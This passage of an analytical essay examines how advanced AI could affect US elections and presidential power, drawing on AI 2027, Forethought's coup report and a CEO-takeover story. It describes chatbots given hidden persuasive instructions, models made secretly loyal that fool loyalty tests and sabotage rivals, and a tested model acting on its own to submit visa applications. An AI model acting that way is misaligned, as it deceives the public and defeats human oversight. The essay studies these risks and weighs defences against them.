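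Fake recordings have drawn more attention than any of these methods. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee posted an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, speaking words he had given to a reporter. The campaign chapters of AI 2027 describe nothing similar. The text experiments can't show how well such fakes work, because a voter who hears a familiar voice may stop checking the content.

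The largest use of AI to win votes may not involve a campaign. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Users of the social network X also publicly ask its chatbot, Grok, to settle political arguments. Luettgau and colleagues, whom the 2026 team cites, found that chatbots raised political knowledge as effectively as internet searches did. Campaigns struggle to get voters' attention, but chatbot users start the conversation themselves and come back the next day. Whoever trains the chatbot therefore has more access to voters than any candidate.

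### The hidden instruction

In the AI Futures Project's story, the public version of Safer-4, released in May 2028, has secret instructions to make people feel more positive about AI. The committee has a rule for how candidates may use its AI, but no such rule for its own use.

Equal access doesn't offset this, because neither party is arguing the other side. The instruction also favors the Vice President, because the administration's record of pushing AI forward is less of a burden when voters like AI more. The opponent can use Safer-4 to write a speech about the dangers of an unaccountable committee, but the audience will have been talking to the committee's product all summer.

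Hackenburg and colleagues describe the same problem without referring to any scenario. They argue that when both sides of a contest have the best AI, power can pass to the companies that supply it, which can decide which positions their models will defend. This could happen even if all users had equal access.

Real companies can give a chatbot instructions that its users don't see. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. A subtler instruction, or a preference that came from training, would be much harder to spot. Listeners in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing even false claims, and whether they thought they had been lied to was almost unrelated to how often the persuader had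 said something inaccurate.

Three other findings suggest that the instruction could work. AI changes opinions on issues more than votes for famous candidates. It has the most effect on people who start out opposed, and most of the public in the story does. Although the effect of one conversation fades within months, a chatbot that people use every day can keep renewing it. But the experimental models argued openly, for a median of 14 minutes. An assistant that has to hide its purpose while helping with recipes and tax returns would have fewer chances to persuade and would have to use them more carefully, so each conversation would probably have less effect.

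Competition also matters, because in 2026 a person who distrusts one company's chatbot can ask another's, and journalists can compare the answers. By spring in the story, OpenBrain has absorbed its American rivals, so few people would have an equally capable AI to compare with OpenBrain's. AI 2027 gives no figures that would separate the instruction's effect from that of other events that summer. It describes Americans as optimistic about AI for the first time in years only in July, after the treaty, and good news alone could explain that.

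On balance, the evidence better supports the idea that a hidden instruction could decide an election than the idea that a brilliant adviser could. A hidden instruction needs only an AI somewhat like today's and a very large audience, while the adviser would need abilities nobody has measured. Vargiu and Nai expect that campaign rules will probably have to make companies disclose what they trained their models to do, as well as tell people when they are talking to an AI. In AI 2027, such a disclosure rule would have let the opposition candidate learn that the voters' AI was working against him, which the equal access rule did not.

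## Whether the winner would control the AI

In the AI Futures Project's story, members of the public ask the Vice President at town halls in September 2028 who controls the AIs. He gives no details, but alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4 and know how to use it. He means the Oversight Committee. His opponent demands more information and argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow when events are moving so fast. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins the election two months later.

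The Vice President is right that Congress couldn't direct Safer-4 from day to day. In the story, almost a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed, and 535 legislators couldn't approve all their tasks. But Congress could decide by law whose orders the AI obeys, what it must refuse and who can read its records. Those decisions come up rarely, and Congress could make them much as it sets the size and budget of the armed forces without directing battles. The Vice President's answer ignores this kind of control, which would matter most if the committee turned against the voters.

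### Whose orders the AI follows

OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow a written specification, the Spec. In November 2027 the Spec is vague about who is in charge, but it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. The committee then rewrites it. By then the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. An order the committee has formally approved now outranks an order from any individual leader, and any change to the Spec needs the full committee's approval.

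If the challenger won, he would take the President's seat in January 2029. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain how members join or leave, but a new president would presumably replace the government officials and would have no obvious way to replace the executives. His side would then hold between a third (5 of 15) and two-thirds (10 of 15) of the seats. On an evenly divided committee, he would need at least one executive's vote to get an order approved. If "full" sign-off means that every member must agree, he would need the executives' consent to put the AI under Congress, and they would need his to change the Spec.

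The new president could threaten to cancel the defense contract that gives the committee its authority. But cancelling the contract wouldn't retrain Safer-4, which would still obey the committee over any one official, even if the law supported the president.

A challenger's victory would more certainly change what the president knows. The new president could probably learn from the committee's shared logs that the public version of Safer-4 contains hidden instructions and that the treaty with China has secret terms, and he could tell Congress. Committee members with something to hide would have a strong reason to protect themselves before he took office on 20 January.

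He might also drop his proposal once he had a seat on the committee, because giving control to Congress would mean giving up some of his own. As a candidate in 2007, Barack Obama said a president couldn't authorize a military attack alone except to stop an actual or imminent threat. As president in 2011, he ordered air strikes on Libya without a vote in Congress.

### Surrender power or subvert democracy

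In an appendix called "So who rules the future?", the AI Futures Project argues that the committee's position in 2028, when it has the hard power but mostly leaves democratic politics alone, can't last long. Eventually people would realize how much power comes with controlling the AI and demand that power back. The committee would then have to give it up or use the AI to subvert or end democracy.

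The authors expect people to find out who runs the country because capable AI becomes so cheap that anyone could have one investigate. The committee could prevent that by letting the public use only AIs that conceal the truth, and the authors would count a permanent restriction like this as subverting democracy. Their account of 2029 comes close to it, since the AI adviser on people's phones does its best to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and its skill at public relations smooths over much of the dissent.

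A split among its members could lead the committee to surrender control. If some members plotted against democracy, others might alert the press or Congress, and Congress would probably demand control for itself or another democratic body. Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the armed forces opposed it. But a divided committee couldn't use the AIs for only one side, so Congress would have influence, and some committee members might not want to defend the less democratic side in public. Control could then pass to Congress and perhaps eventually to the public. The authors would welcome even the first step, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders.

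The other path needs ambitious members with no moral objection. They could purge or overrule colleagues who resisted, or win them over with concessions. Some might act out of fear, because a superintelligent investigator working for someone else could uncover whatever they did while gaining power. They would also have what the authors call perhaps the most convenient path to power in history, since the AI could identify plans that were very unlikely to fail and could even keep the result looking democratic.

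AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. It adds that Safer-4 could have foreseen all this, so the main struggle probably took place in 2028, and by 2030 every member likely knows whether their hold on power is secure. It doesn't specify whether the struggle ended before or after the November vote. If it ended before, other people had already settled how much power a president would have when voters chose one. If it was still going on, a challenger who favored Congress and brought in new officials might have changed the outcome.

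An election appears as a check on power only in a footnote about members of Congress who want to seize power. Other members might be able to delay them until the next election, when the public could vote. Congress already shares control of the AI at that point, so the footnote describes a later stage than November 2028. The wait could last up to two years, which is a long time at the pace of AI 2027. The footnote still supports the challenger's proposal, because voters can replace the whole House every two years but can't vote an executive off the committee.

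### How AI could replace the people who say no

An American president has no legal power to cancel an election. Congress sets the date, the states run the vote, and the Constitution ends the term on 20 January. A president who wanted to stay after losing would need other people to break the law for him. After the 2020 election, Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat, and the secretary refused. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign if Trump put a more compliant lawyer in charge of the department, and Vice President Pence declined to reject electoral votes.

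Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could make such refusals useless. The gradual loss of citizens' bargaining power would take years, but a coup could happen much faster. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI that replaced soldiers and civil servants would remove the obstacle their loyalty poses to a coup.

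In one of the report's examples, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a dangerous rivalry with another country. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but they are in a hurry and never decide which comes first. If a president lost an election, robots like these might keep protecting him after his term ended, whereas human soldiers would have recognized his successor.

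Forethought also warns about loyal AI in electoral commissions. That would be harder to arrange in the United States than in a country with one national commission, because states and counties count the votes and the president doesn't command their staff.

The election could also go ahead normally and produce a winner whom the AI only pretends to obey. A company's chief executive might tell its AIs to make the next generation *secretly loyal* to him, so that they appear to serve their users while advancing his interests. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems the armed forces use. The new president might discover this only after giving an order the chief executive opposed.

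A leader with exclusive access to superhuman AI advice might not need to cancel elections. In another of Forethought's examples, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a government agency and keeps the best AI strategists for himself. His party wins landslides. He has the AI stage a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers, and eventually he dissolves the legislature with little opposition. This route doesn't require robot soldiers, so it could come earlier than the others. However, the AI persuasion measured so far is much too weak to produce landslides.

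All of these routes need AI far more capable than today's. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years, which would be after the 2028 election but possibly during the winner's term. Even in AI 2027, the American robot army of May 2028 is much smaller than the human army. That does not rule out a coup, because a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

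### Safeguards

Forethought wants developers and governments to agree on rules before AI can help anyone stage a coup, enforce them by technical means, and share access to AI widely enough that powerful people can check one another. The committee in AI 2027 adopts only some of these safeguards.

| What Forethought recommends | What happens in the Slowdown ending |
|---|---|
| AI follows the law even when a leader orders otherwise | Unclear. OpenBrain's early Spec forbids breaking the law, but the story doesn't explain what the AI would do if the committee ordered it to |
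| AI refuses to help anyone secretly change the goals of future AI | Yes, from November 2027 |
| Several independent people can review how leaders use the AI | Partly. Committee members and their staff can read the logs, but few members support the opposition |
| Legislators from all major parties know what the AI can do and what rules it follows | The story describes no such arrangement |
| The government buys from several independent AI developers | No. The President has merged the American projects |
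| AI never subtly influences the people it talks to | No. The public version has secret instructions |

The rule about obeying the law is hardest to apply when the law is in dispute, as it could be after a close election. Developers could train AI to accept the rulings of a court or committee. But if a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and Congress, soldiers would probably ignore it, while an AI trained to defer completely would help the court take over. Forethought thinks it is more promising to have AI predict what such a body would decide if its members acted in good faith, and recommends testing the AI in advance on a very large number of strange and controversial cases. The AI Futures Project suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to the human armed forces. That would work only if the human forces were still strong enough to settle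 it.

A leader could also remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought concedes this but expects some safeguards to be hard to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing access to information. Forethought also thinks that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards that a determined plotter could get around might still prevent most attempts.

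### A chief executive behind the president

The AI Futures Project returned to the problem in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025). The story keeps the pace of AI 2027, but OpenBrain's chief executive takes power, and the election of a new president does not change who governs.

In this fictional version, OpenBrain's chief executive fears in August 2027 that the government is about to take charge. He has an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he gets a few submissive employees to give it the access it needs. It then makes OpenBrain's next model secretly loyal to him. The President creates the Oversight Committee soon afterwards, and the chief executive loses his special privileges, but the new model still works for him. Rival companies demand the right to test it for hidden loyalties, and the government agrees, but the model fools their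 tests.

In 2028 the AI helps all ambitious people with speeches and strategy, but it helps the chief executive and his allies more and sometimes sabotages his rivals. One of those allies wins the presidential election and makes the chief executive a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until the president is a figurehead. When the United States and China divide up space, diplomats negotiate with the chief executive, and the two presidents meet afterwards to shake hands.

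A different winner in November would probably have slowed his rise, because he would have lost his friend in the White House. But the AI would have been just as loyal to him, and the new president would have depended on it for advice. The main decision came fifteen months before the vote, and the public didn't know about it.

The AI Futures Project writes in footnotes that if the chief executive preferred a military coup, the AI would probably manufacture a constitutional crisis as an excuse, perhaps a controversy over the 2028 election. The chief executive could also become president without running if the Vice President resigned over a scandal, the President nominated him as the replacement, and the President then left office too. Gerald Ford reached the presidency in 1974 through a similar sequence of vacancies, though both houses of Congress had first confirmed him as vice president.

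The group's members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. The scenario in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* requires one company to have a commanding lead, and developers to be good at giving AI goals but bad at checking them. The article acknowledges some tension between the last two conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation could raise the odds of success at most tenfold.

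The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent all this more easily than it could prevent misalignment, mainly by monitoring everyone at the company, including its chief. The government would have to start before AI could hide its goals. In the story's timeline, that means the administration already in office would have to act. If AI developed a few years more slowly, the winner of the 2028 election would have to do it instead.

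### What a president can do to AI companies

In the real United States of late 2026, no committee is in charge of the AI companies. The president can't give orders to their models, but he can put a good deal of pressure on the companies.

The quickest way for a president to control AI is an executive order, but a successor can cancel one just as quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies share safety test results with the government. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of that requirement in January 2024. Trump ended it by repealing the order on his return to office, according to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (WTOP News, 2026). The repeal had less effect on what companies could build, because they had been required to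 report test results, not to stop training.

Export controls have also changed with the presidency. The Biden administration issued a rule in its last days limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Export controls give a president considerable influence over foreign rivals and chipmakers, but much less over an American company that trains its models in the United States.

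In AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five companies' AGI projects. The real act lets a president make companies put defense contracts first. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, it doesn't typically allow the government to seize companies or dictate every aspect of a product's design, and companies can challenge its use in court. President Truman, who signed the act in 1950, seized the country's steel mills two years later to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without relying on any law that authorized the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. That was fast for a court, but in AI 2027 superintelligence arrives just as soon after the President decides to race China.

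A president can also take away a company's government business. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's AI, and the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon said it would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could bar tens of thousands of contractors from using Anthropic's AI in Pentagon work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI*. Anthropic said it would challenge the label in court.

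This was a partial test of Forethought's idea that contracts can restrain a government. The Pentagon couldn't get Anthropic to change its terms by asking, but that same day OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said the agreement included principles against mass surveillance and for human responsibility over weapons. If so, two suppliers insisted on similar limits, but the government could still buy from any third supplier willing to drop them. Losing federal customers also didn't stop Anthropic from developing AI, and METR found in the autumn that its progress had sped up.

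Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to your Commander-in-Chief", as quoted in Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). Forethought's fictional head of state uses the same title to demand obedient robots. But Trump's position also has a good democratic argument behind it, because voters elected him, not Anthropic's chief executive. That argument depends on the president leaving when voters choose someone else, so it matters a great deal whether military AI would obey him after that.

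Trump's AI policy also shifted during 2026 without a change of president, at least once in response to an alarming event. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order that invited companies to give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but gave the government no authority to block a release. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that by the end of that month the White House was pushing for limits on the two companies' latest models, and critics were objecting. In October, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, which led to the first action by Trump's AI task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

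Congress and the states limit what any winner could do. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress controls the money for federal contracts. An executive order can't repeal state laws, such as California's rules for large AI developers. Congress could override state laws, but the Senate refused to do so in 2025.

Congress could also give the government powers it now lacks, as Hawley's evaluation bill and Sanders's ban on superintelligence would. Without such a law, a president who had promised to halt a dangerous training run would probably have to persuade the company to stop, or order it to stop and hope the courts upheld the order.
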